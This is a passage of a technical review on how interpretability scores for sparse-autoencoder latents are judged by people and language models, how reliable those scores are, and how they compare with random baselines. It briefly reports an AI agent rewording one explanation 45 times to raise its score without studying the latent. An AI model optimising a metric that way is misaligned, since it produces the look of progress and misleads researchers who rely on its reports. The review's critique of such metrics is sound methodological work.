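So far, the examples seem to count more against the scorer than against the experts. Earlier results support this. In 2023, people's explanations were better than GPT-4's. In 2024, EleutherAI found that people's and models' explanations scored about the same, although one of its researchers explained only 35 latents, while the models explained 350. It also warned that people don't write explanations to score well on detection or fuzzing. The drop in people's scores, from level with the models' to more than 20 points behind,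 is too large for better explainers alone to explain, since Delphi's explanations came from a small model that read the examples only once.

When Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent optimised explanations for a score, it rephrased one latent's explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating the latent any further. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept whichever scored highest beat both Delphi and the agent. A score's correlation with human judgement, if measured on ordinary explanations, may not hold for explanations selected to maximise that score.

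### Agreement on latents doesn't settle the order of dictionaries

Researchers who propose a new autoencoder mostly report its average score, and the studies above correlated scores for single latents or explanations. Those are different kinds of evidence. Suppose people and a model score five latents from each of two dictionaries, and the model rates every latent in dictionary A exactly 10 points too low:

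| | Scores of the five latents | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A, people | 95, 85, 75, 65, 55 | 75 |
| Dictionary A, model | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 | 65 |
| Dictionary B, people | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 |
| Dictionary B, model | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 |

On average, people score dictionary A 5 points higher than dictionary B, while the model scores B 5 points higher than A. Yet within each dictionary the model's scores correlate perfectly with people's, and across all ten latents the correlation is 0.94, higher than in any of the studies above. Latents in the same dictionary differ by up to 40 points, while the dictionaries' averages differ by only 5, so the correlation depends almost entirely on differences within dictionaries and barely drops when the model ranks the two dictionaries in the wrong order.

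Averaging a language model's scores over many latents cancels random errors in individual scores, but not an error shared by a whole dictionary. Coherence scores for topic models failed in a similar way, ranking some models as the best when people did not.

A scorer might underrate a dictionary because more of its latents are best described by their effect on the output, which detection can't reward. It might also underrate one with more latents for spelling patterns, such as tokens ending in "u", which people can see but language models often miss. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that even the best explanations scored 77% on average for latents spread over many different tokens, compared with 92% for latents that fire mostly on one token. They tested only five latents of each kind, and people may find the spread-out latents harder too. But if those latents are harder for the scorer than for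 people, its scores will favour dictionaries full of single-token latents.

Comparing groups of units, Paulo and colleagues found much higher model scores for latents than for neurons, as human raters did. Models and people seem to differ on the effect of layer depth. Human raters judged more attention latents to be interpretable in the first layer of GPT-2 Small than in the ninth, whereas Paulo and colleagues' scores for Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers. Both results could be correct, because the dictionaries came from different models and different parts of the layer. The difference could also reflect a bias in the scorer, since Paulo and colleagues note that explanations that name common tokens without their context tend to do badly on detection.

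Differences between types of autoencoder are usually much smaller than the difference between latents and neurons. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the best four of the five types averaged between 91.2% and 92.4%, so a bias of just over one point could reverse the order of any two of them.

### Correcting the scores with a small human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between a few human judgements and a large number of possibly biased model scores. They can have the model score every latent, have people judge a random sample of the same latents, and use the sample to estimate the model's average error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the model's score for latent *i* is *f*ᵢ and people's score is *y*ᵢ, the estimate for a dictionary of *N* latents with a human sample of *n* is

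$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{sample}} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the model's average over the whole dictionary. The second is how much higher people scored the sampled latents than the model did. Here it is for larger versions of dictionaries A and B, with 10,000 latents each:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average, all 10,000 latents | 65 | 70 |
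| Model's average, 100 sampled latents | 64 | 71 |
| People's average, same 100 latents | 74 | 71 |
| Correction | +10 | 0 |
| Corrected average | 75 | 70 |

The correction restores the right order. It also does better than the human sample alone, in which A leads by only 3 points because the sample from A was slightly harder than average and the sample from B slightly easier. The formula uses the model's scores to adjust for this. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.74 within each dictionary, the standard error of the difference between A and B falls from 2.8 points with human scores alone to 2.0 with the correction.

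How much the model helps depends on the correlation between its scores and human judgements. At 0.59, the value for detection in Paulo and colleagues' study, 100 human judgements are worth about 120. At 0.74 they are worth about 190, and at 0.84 about 310. Below 0.5, this simple version is worse than ignoring the model, although a refined version avoids the problem by giving the model's scores less weight when they are less reliable. These gains are modest, and the main benefit is that the result no longer depends on the model being unbiased.

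The sample has to be random, and each dictionary needs its own, because a correction estimated on dictionary A doesn't measure the model's error on dictionary B. The method corrects only averages, so it can't identify which latents the model got wrong. If the human judges are unusually strict or see patterns that aren't there, the corrected average will share those faults.

Published examples of this method with dictionary latents are hard to find, if there are any. The closest work, on image neurons, is *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*. Its importance sampling makes each neuron's score cheaper to estimate, but the paper doesn't use a human sample to correct model scores for a whole dictionary.

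Jin and colleagues came close to having the necessary data. They had model scores for 128 latents per autoencoder, and people did the same task on 30 latents. But those 30 were spread across two types of autoencoder at five sparsity levels, an average of three per autoencoder. Given how often people and the model disagreed, a correction based on three latents would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, much larger than the 0.3-point difference between the two types' average scores.

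## Do model-generated scores rank latents and dictionaries consistently?

Someone who uses scores to choose individual latents needs those scores to stay similar when the pipeline runs again on different examples. Correcting a dictionary's average with a human sample doesn't make them steadier. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found that average detection scores barely changed between runs, but most of the top-ranked latents were different.

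### Four choices, changed one at a time

The team used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and one of 65,536 for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Each experiment covered about 250 latents. Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent from up to ten passages that strongly activated it, then scored the explanation by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

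Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced purity in *FADE*. It measures whether a latent's strong activations are exclusive to the concept in its explanation. A language model rates passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and the program discards the ambiguous 1s. It sorts the rest by activation, strongest first, and computes the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

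Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the first *j* passages that express the concept, and *r*ⱼ is the share of all concept passages that are among those *j*. Suppose six passages remain, and the first, second and fourth express the concept. Purity is then (1 + 1 + ¾)/3, or 0.92. If the second, fifth and sixth express it instead, purity is 0.47. A low value means that other kinds of passage also activate the latent strongly, either because the latent has several meanings or because its explanation is wrong.

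Van der Ben and colleagues changed four parts of this pipeline in turn. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, treating each version of the pipeline as a rater. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: the Pile (mixed web text), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or code | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
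| Draw: five sets of ten passages from the latent's top 100 | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explaining model: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation changed simulation and detection scores little, but drawing new examples changed them a lot. Even similar explanations can get different scores. One Pythia latent got nearly the same explanation from all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

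The team concludes that fuzzing is unreliable in every condition. The problem may be this version of the test, because average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and a scorer that barely beats guessing can't rank latents consistently. In Paulo and colleagues' study, fuzzing agreed with people better than any other score did. Detection scores may also be affected, since the published detection prompt includes an instruction about mislabelled tokens that makes sense only for fuzzing.

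### Steady averages, changing lists

An average can stay the same while every latent changes places, as in these invented detection scores:

| Latent | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The best latent is A the first time, C the second and B the third. Someone comparing whole dictionaries would see no problem, but someone choosing the top latent for an experiment would choose a different one each time.

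In the real data, average detection scores across the five draws ranged only from 0.611 to 0.629 on Pythia and from 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus. To see whether the same latents came out on top, van der Ben and colleagues compared top-*k* lists *A* and *B* from different draws:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

*J* is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With *N* = 240 latents and lists of ten, the *J* expected by chance is 0.021, or less than half a shared latent on average.

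For detection, top-ten lists from different draws overlapped 2.1 times as much as expected by chance on Pythia and 1.0 times on Apertus. For simulation, the ratios were 0.8 and 1.0. Fuzzing lists overlapped most, at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, but even at 6.2, two lists share only two or three of their ten latents.

Tied scores make top-ten overlap a harsh test of detection. With ten activating passages and ten others, a detection score moves in steps of 0.05, so dozens of latents may tie for the last few places in the top ten. This could help explain why the two explaining models' top tens shared only about one latent on Pythia, although reliability across all latents was 0.747.

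### When a whole draw scores higher

Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but simulation is a large exception, averaging −0.12 on Pythia in one draw and 0.52 in another. If the draws were independent across latents, an average over more than 200 latents should vary by only a few hundredths. The five averages on Apertus were also within 0.07 of those on Pythia, and in the same order. The draws therefore probably had something in common across latents. For example, the program may have used the same random seed and picked the same ranks from every latent's list of 100 passages.

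These shared shifts affect the reliability figures, because the version of the statistic used here for draws is misleading when a condition raises or lowers all the scores together (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with the shifts removed, gives simulation a reliability of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very low. The top-ten lists also point to low reliability, since a shift shared by all latents doesn't change their order.

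### Did the pipeline matter more than the architecture?

The study's headline claim is that pipeline choices account for more of the variance in scores than the type of autoencoder does. The team estimated a variance σ² for each source and reported it as a share of the total:

$$\text{share of source } f = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_{\text{text}}^2+\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2+\sigma_{\text{explainer}}^2+\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2+\sigma_{\text{type}}^2}$$

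(The paper's own formula also puts lasting differences between latents in the total, but its published shares add up to about 100% without them.)

For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50%, the text for 38% and the type of autoencoder for 2%. For detection on Apertus, the text accounts for 46%. According to the paper's main text, the type of autoencoder accounts for at most 11% for any score, but the full table gives 15% for detection on Apertus, with an interval of 9% to 23%.

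These shares measure two different things. The share for autoencoder type can reflect only differences between averages, because individual latents can't be matched across dictionaries. The other shares seem to measure how much individual latents' scores change, since recalculating them that way for simulation on Pythia nearly reproduces the published percentages. Most of those changes cancel out in an average over 250 latents. The claim is therefore a good warning about individual latents, but it doesn't show that pipeline choices would reverse a comparison of dictionary averages.

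The evidence from the averages on Apertus is mixed. The BatchTopK dictionary led the Matryoshka and standard ones by 0.08 on detection, far more than its average varied between draws. But the same dictionary averaged 0.70 in this comparison and 0.62 in the experiment on explaining models, a gap as large as its lead, even though both used the same text and explainer. Different latents may have qualified for the two experiments.

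The study also supports few conclusions about autoencoder types in general, because it tested only three types, with one dictionary of each per language model. On Apertus, the dictionaries differed in training length, and one was smaller than the others. The published sparsity figures imply that the standard dictionary had about 4,000 latents active per token, compared with roughly 160 for the other two.

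### Latents that are alike, or belong to one kind of text

Low reliability may only mean that the items were similar, as with human raters. Suppose a new draw typically moves a latent's score by 0.05. If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, reliability is 0.90. If the standard deviation is only 0.023, reliability falls to 0.17, although the noise is the same. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* makes the same point about brain scans, where researchers can raise reliability by choosing participants who differ more in age.

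Detection scores within a draw had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 to 0.06, which identical latents could produce by chance. An average score of 0.61 with no false alarms means that the scorer recognised 22% of activating passages. With ten activating passages per latent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.065. The latents may have been alike, or the test may have been too short to separate them. In either case, a top-ten list from this test contains little information, but a longer test on more varied latents could be much more informative.

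Changes between text collections may instead occur because a latent is specific to one kind of text. One Pythia latent got an explanation about bacterial species from the Pile and another about computer viruses from code. Both explanations could be right, and the latent's simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88 across the four collections. Other latents may have nothing to respond to in some collections. Of the Pythia latents tested, 258 were active in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so specialised latents are unlikely to explain all the disagreement.

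### Averaging draws

If one draw has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *m* independent draws:

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

For detection on Pythia, *r* is 0.178. Reaching 0.75, which the team counts as good, takes

$$m = \frac{0.75\,(1-0.178)}{0.178\,(1-0.75)} \approx 13.9$$

or 14 draws. The confidence interval for *r* allows anything from 10 to 21. On Apertus, where *r* is 0.071, it would take about 40. Five draws, the number in the study, would raise the Pythia figure to 0.52.

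Averaging may partly explain why other studies found strong correlations between models' scores and people's. A score with reliability *r* can't be expected to correlate with an independent human score at more than √*r*, even if the human score has no noise. For a reliability of 0.178, that limit is 0.42. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 for detection, so their scores must have been more reliable. When they compared ways of writing explanations, they tested each latent on 200 passages instead of 20. If ten times as many passages help as much as ten draws, reliability rises to 0.68 and the limit to 0.83. This estimate is optimistic, because using more passages doesn't average out differences between explanations. Paulo and Belrose avoided that problem by testing latents without explanations.

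Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between their annotators' scores and their model's. Test length can't explain it, because they used only 15 passages per latent. But the annotators and the model judged the same passages. A set that happened to be easy would have raised both scores, so chance differences in passage difficulty counted as agreement. The correlation would probably have been lower if the model had judged different passages from the annotators.

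### Rerunning a benchmark

The study seems to have had no direct replication or published reply. The closest independent check is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which measures how much SAEBench's scores vary when the dictionary stays the same. Chanin ran SAEBench's interpretability test, a form of detection, five times on one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000 random latents each time. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs. Three other dictionaries gave similar standard deviations.

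This fits the steady detection averages in the draw experiment. Chanin calculates that two dictionaries scored once each must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gaps among the best four autoencoder types in Jin and colleagues' comparison were smaller than this, but those figures average several autoencoders, so they aren't strictly comparable.

Training the same kind of autoencoder again changes its score, which adds to the noise from scoring itself. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. The differences in interpretability score between variants were too small to separate from the variation between training runs and between checkpoints of the same run. So even when rescoring one dictionary gives almost the same average each time, that average may not show which of two similar designs is better.

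Neither repeatability study tests whether the scores measure interpretability, and scores can be consistent without measuring it. For example, a program that scored each latent by its position in the dictionary would give the same scores every time.

### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking stability by rerunning the scoring with one choice changed, preferably the draw, and looking for a reliability of at least 0.5 and a top-*k* overlap of at least twice the chance level. None of their four scores reached a reliability of 0.5 across draws. They also give a minimum reporting checklist, most of which applies to human ratings with small changes.

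| Item | For model-generated scores | For human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Name, size and kind of text | The same |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them | The same |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | Number of separate example sets rated for each latent |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model | Who the raters were, how many took part and what instructions they had |
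| Stability | Intraclass correlation, top-*k* overlap or both | Agreement between raters, and each rater's consistency on new examples |

The checklist omits the scoring model, which the team kept fixed. Puri and colleagues found that the choice of scoring model affects the ratings that purity is based on. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1. Adding the scoring model to the checklist is practical, since Liu and colleagues checked whether their own scores were consistent across scoring models.

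Human studies have mostly neglected how ratings depend on which examples are drawn. Raters usually see one set of examples per latent, and two people who agree about that set might both change their minds after seeing another. Researchers could test this with little extra work by giving each rater a second dashboard, with different examples, for twenty or thirty of the latents, mixed in among the others and not marked as repeats.

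## Do latents score better than random baselines?

A high score that is consistent across raters and draws may still not reflect what the dictionary or the network learned. To interpret it, we need to know what a dictionary would score if it, or the network it came from, had learned little or nothing. In the image tests, for example, people beat chance even when the reference images were uninformative. For dictionaries, the baseline score depends on whether researchers randomise the dictionary or the network. Latents have clearly outscored random directions, but dictionaries trained on networks with random weights have often scored about as well as dictionaries from trained networks. Nearly all of these scores came from language models.

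### What each baseline leaves to chance

| Baseline | What is random | What still learns from data | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Every direction | The network | Almost any direction in this network looks interpretable |
| Frozen decoder | The latents' directions | The network, and the encoder that decides when latents fire | A high score doesn't require learned directions |
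| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions, which can move only a limited distance | The network, the encoder and, to some extent, the directions | Limited changes to random directions are enough |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide what activates each latent | The network, the directions and the firing thresholds | Arbitrary firing patterns look interpretable |
| Random-weight network | The network's weights | The whole dictionary | The text and the network's design are enough, without anything the network learned |

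A dictionary's latents could well score higher than random directions but no higher than latents from a dictionary trained on a random-weight network. Dictionary learning would then have found something clearer than an arbitrary direction, but not necessarily anything the trained network had learned.

### Latents against random directions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) compared latents from small Pythia models with random directions, single coordinates of the residual stream, and directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. ICA finds directions whose distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve, for example because the values are usually near zero and occasionally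 very large.

The team scored 150 units of each kind by simulation. For each unit, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five strongly activating fragments of text, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. Scores varied among the first five latents in one dictionary. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

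On average, latents scored far higher than every alternative in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth. Latents only matched ICA in layer 4 and barely beat the alternatives in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in later layers may be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 wasn't shown that effect. Single coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as we would expect if those coordinates have no special meaning.

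A random direction is at a disadvantage in this test because it is active much more often than a latent. The team set its negative values to zero, which would typically leave it active on about half of all tokens, while a latent is inactive on nearly all of them. Predicting a latent on the mixed fragments therefore mostly means telling strong activations from zero. When the team used only random fragments, all the scores fell, but latents still scored highest, especially in the early layers.

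The comparison with ICA is less secure. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) argues that the 2023 study used an unoptimised version of ICA that often fails to converge on language models. Liu and Han built a more stable version, and expert annotators could usefully label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components. The annotators knew they were looking at ICA components and rated nothing else, so this doesn't show how ICA compares with latents or random directions. It does suggest that people can find many readable directions without a sparse autoencoder.

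### The shuffled network of 2023

A latent might beat random directions only because it reflects patterns in the text, not anything the network learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept their values but put them in a meaningless order. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for them.

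When Claude predicted activations from explanations, the shuffled network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's because of single-token latents. The team counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top activation interval. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they were more consistent, often firing on the same token even when their activations were weakest. Claude can predict such a latent's activations almost perfectly from an explanation like "the token 'file'". Among the remaining latents, the trained network scored higher, and the shuffled network's latents scored about as badly as neurons.

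An average can hide this completely, as these invented scores show:

| | Single-token latents | Other latents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 30% of latents, scoring 0.95 | 70% of latents, scoring 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Shuffled network | 80% of latents, scoring 0.97 | 20% of latents, scoring 0.55 | 0.89 |

The trained network's latents scored higher on the human rubric than the shuffled network's. Like the automated scores, the human scores for the shuffled network fell into two groups, one at zero and one well above it. But even the higher group scored below the trained network's latents, because the rubric also counts sensible effects on the output, and a shuffled network has none.

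A perfectly clear single-token latent in the shuffled network can get at most 11 of the 14 marks, all for its activations and the rater's interpretation. The other three marks are for outputs. If the rubric had no marks for outputs, the trained network's median could have been as low as 9, and the shuffled network's clear latents might have matched or beaten it. The group of latents at zero would still have counted against the shuffled network as a whole.

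The two measures disagreed partly because they measured different things. Claude's score measured how well a description predicts activations, and single-token latents are the easiest to describe. The rubric also considered whether the network makes sensible use of the latent. This made it a better test of whether the network had learned something, but a worse measure of how easy the latent's activations are to understand.

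The team also tested outputs separately, by having Claude use each explanation to judge whether the latent would promote a given token. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained network's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled network's latents. This is good evidence that the network had learned something, since the dictionary's training doesn't involve outputs.

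### Random weights in larger models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. The first used the weights from before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

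The team also built a control from the trained model by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. They then trained TopK autoencoders on every version of the model, usually with 100 million tokens, so the dictionaries learned from data even when the network hadn't.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each dictionary and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. (Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study as having found that automated scores separate trained from random networks. That is true of its test on promoted tokens, but on its activation score the shuffled network came out ahead.)

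The random networks had meaningless weights, but they gave each token the same vector every time, which was enough for a dictionary to learn latents for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". The latents from the control, which had trained weights but no consistent vector for each token, made almost no sense.

To measure how concentrated a latent is on particular tokens, the team used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

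Here *p*ₜ is token *t*'s share of the latent's total activation across its strongest examples. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is split equally among "round", "circular", "spherical" and "cylindrical" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way.

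In the random versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way that one explanation could cover. Researchers hope to find such latents, but the average score did not reveal them.

Some of the random networks' latents may be even clearer than their scores suggest. One fired on the letters "lat" in a web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Its explanation was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", followed by several other vague phrases. A person looking at the highlighted tokens would probably have written a better explanation.

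Low entropy doesn't always mean a latent is simple. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose has an entropy near 0, but it has to use the context to ignore every other "the". Liu and Han's measure could distinguish it from a plain token detector. They feed the network only the target token, then the last two tokens, then three, and so on, until the component is among the 15 most active again. Their component for the word "after" needed one token, while one for repeated section headings needed nearly eight on average. Applying this measure to latents from trained and random networks would show how many of them depend on context.

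### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network intact and restricted the dictionary. Their three baselines are the frozen decoder, soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder in the table above. They mainly studied a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per dictionary, and trained every version on 500 million tokens.

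GPT-4o mini scored each dictionary by explaining 200 randomly chosen latents from their strongest examples, then doing the detection task on 100 new passages per latent, half of which activated the latent. The paper's main result is that the baselines had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. For BatchTopK autoencoders, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

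Whether 0.87 counts as a match for 0.90 depends on what we compare the gap with. An accuracy of 0.87 means 30% more errors than 0.90. The three-point gap is also larger than the gap of about one point among the best four autoencoder types in the study by Jin and colleagues. But each score comes from one training run and 200 latents, so we can't be sure how much of the gap would remain in a repeat.

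A bigger problem is how much the soft-frozen dictionary could learn. Each latent's direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction **r**. It can therefore move as far as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is any direction at right angles to **r**. If training sets **u** to the direction of some concept, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues show that a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't get within 0.8 of an arbitrary concept, but it can still get much closer than chance.

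In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder was still trained. The encoder alone determines when a latent fires, and the interpretability score depends only on when it fires, so training could shape everything the score depends on. Firing patterns were random only in the version with a frozen encoder, which did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues can reply that this is the problem with the score. Researchers read latents and also use their directions to change what the model does, and a score that ignores a latent's direction can't show that the direction is right. They also found that many directions in an ordinary autoencoder were still near their random starting points after 5% of training, when reconstruction was already close to its final quality. Full training may therefore change directions less than people assume,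 although a pattern seen in the first tenth of training doesn't establish where they end up.

The paper also reports near ties on two other tests, but with different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every test. In the test of whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 and full training scored 0.72. In the test of whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing others, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 and full training scored 0.72, but the frozen decoder scored only 0.55.

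### Is a high score for a random network a mistake?

It can be called a mistake because researchers often cite high scores as evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts a network uses. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so if it scores about as well as a trained network, the score is poor evidence for that claim. Single-token latents explain how the two networks can get similar scores.

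Random networks do have real structure for a dictionary to find, however. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, one for each thing present in the text. Multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$W\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The directions change, but the amounts *z*ᵢ don't, so the result is still a sum of a few directions. A latent for "papers" in a random network may therefore correctly describe the network's activations. Real networks also have steps that aren't simple multiplications. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with such steps may even make their inputs sparser. They leave open which of these effects explains their results.

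One can also defend the scores as measures of legibility, meaning how easily someone can understand when a latent fires. A latent that fires only on "papers" is as legible as a latent can be, whatever network it came from. Someone who uses a dictionary to find patterns in a collection of text, as Peng and colleagues propose, may not mind that the network contributed little.

This last view best fits what the scores measure. But if a score measures only legibility, the critics are right on their main point that a high average can't show that a dictionary has revealed how a network works. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstructing activations and finding the directions behind them, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder types explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only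 7% to 9% of the directions, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

These results don't show that dictionaries trained on real networks find only trivial patterns, and both teams explicitly reject that conclusion. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But the results make a single average score hard to interpret. Researchers could report separate scores for latents that need context and those that don't, alongside the same figures for a random-weight network. Separating single-token latents from the rest can also matter for human ratings, as it did in the transcoder comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues.

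### What blind human ratings would add

People seem to have rated these baselines very rarely. The 2023 ratings of the shuffled network are the closest example, but Bricken and colleagues describe them in only a few sentences and don't say how many latents they covered or whether the rater was blind. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, but they didn't judge any latents. Cunningham, Heap, Korznikov and their respective colleagues all used language models to score interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues also looked through some latents themselves, but mostly those with the best scores.

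A blind study could mix random directions and decoys that have no pattern with latents from a trained network, a random-weight network and a frozen-encoder dictionary. Promoted tokens would reveal which latents came from the random-weight network, so raters should judge the activations first and see the promoted tokens on a second screen. Random directions would stand out because they are active so often. Liu and Han found that their values roughly follow a bell curve, so counting a direction as active only when its value is more than about 3.1 standard deviations above its mean would make it fire on roughly 0.1% of tokens, about as often as many latents do.

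Raters could then describe when each unit fires, predict its activations on new text, and judge whether it depends on context. The language models' legibility scores would be accurate if raters found the random network's latents just as clear as the trained network's. If raters found the trained network's latents clearer even with the outputs hidden, people would be noticing something the automated scores don't measure. The most useful comparison would be among latents that depend on context, where the 2023 results suggest the trained network should do much better.
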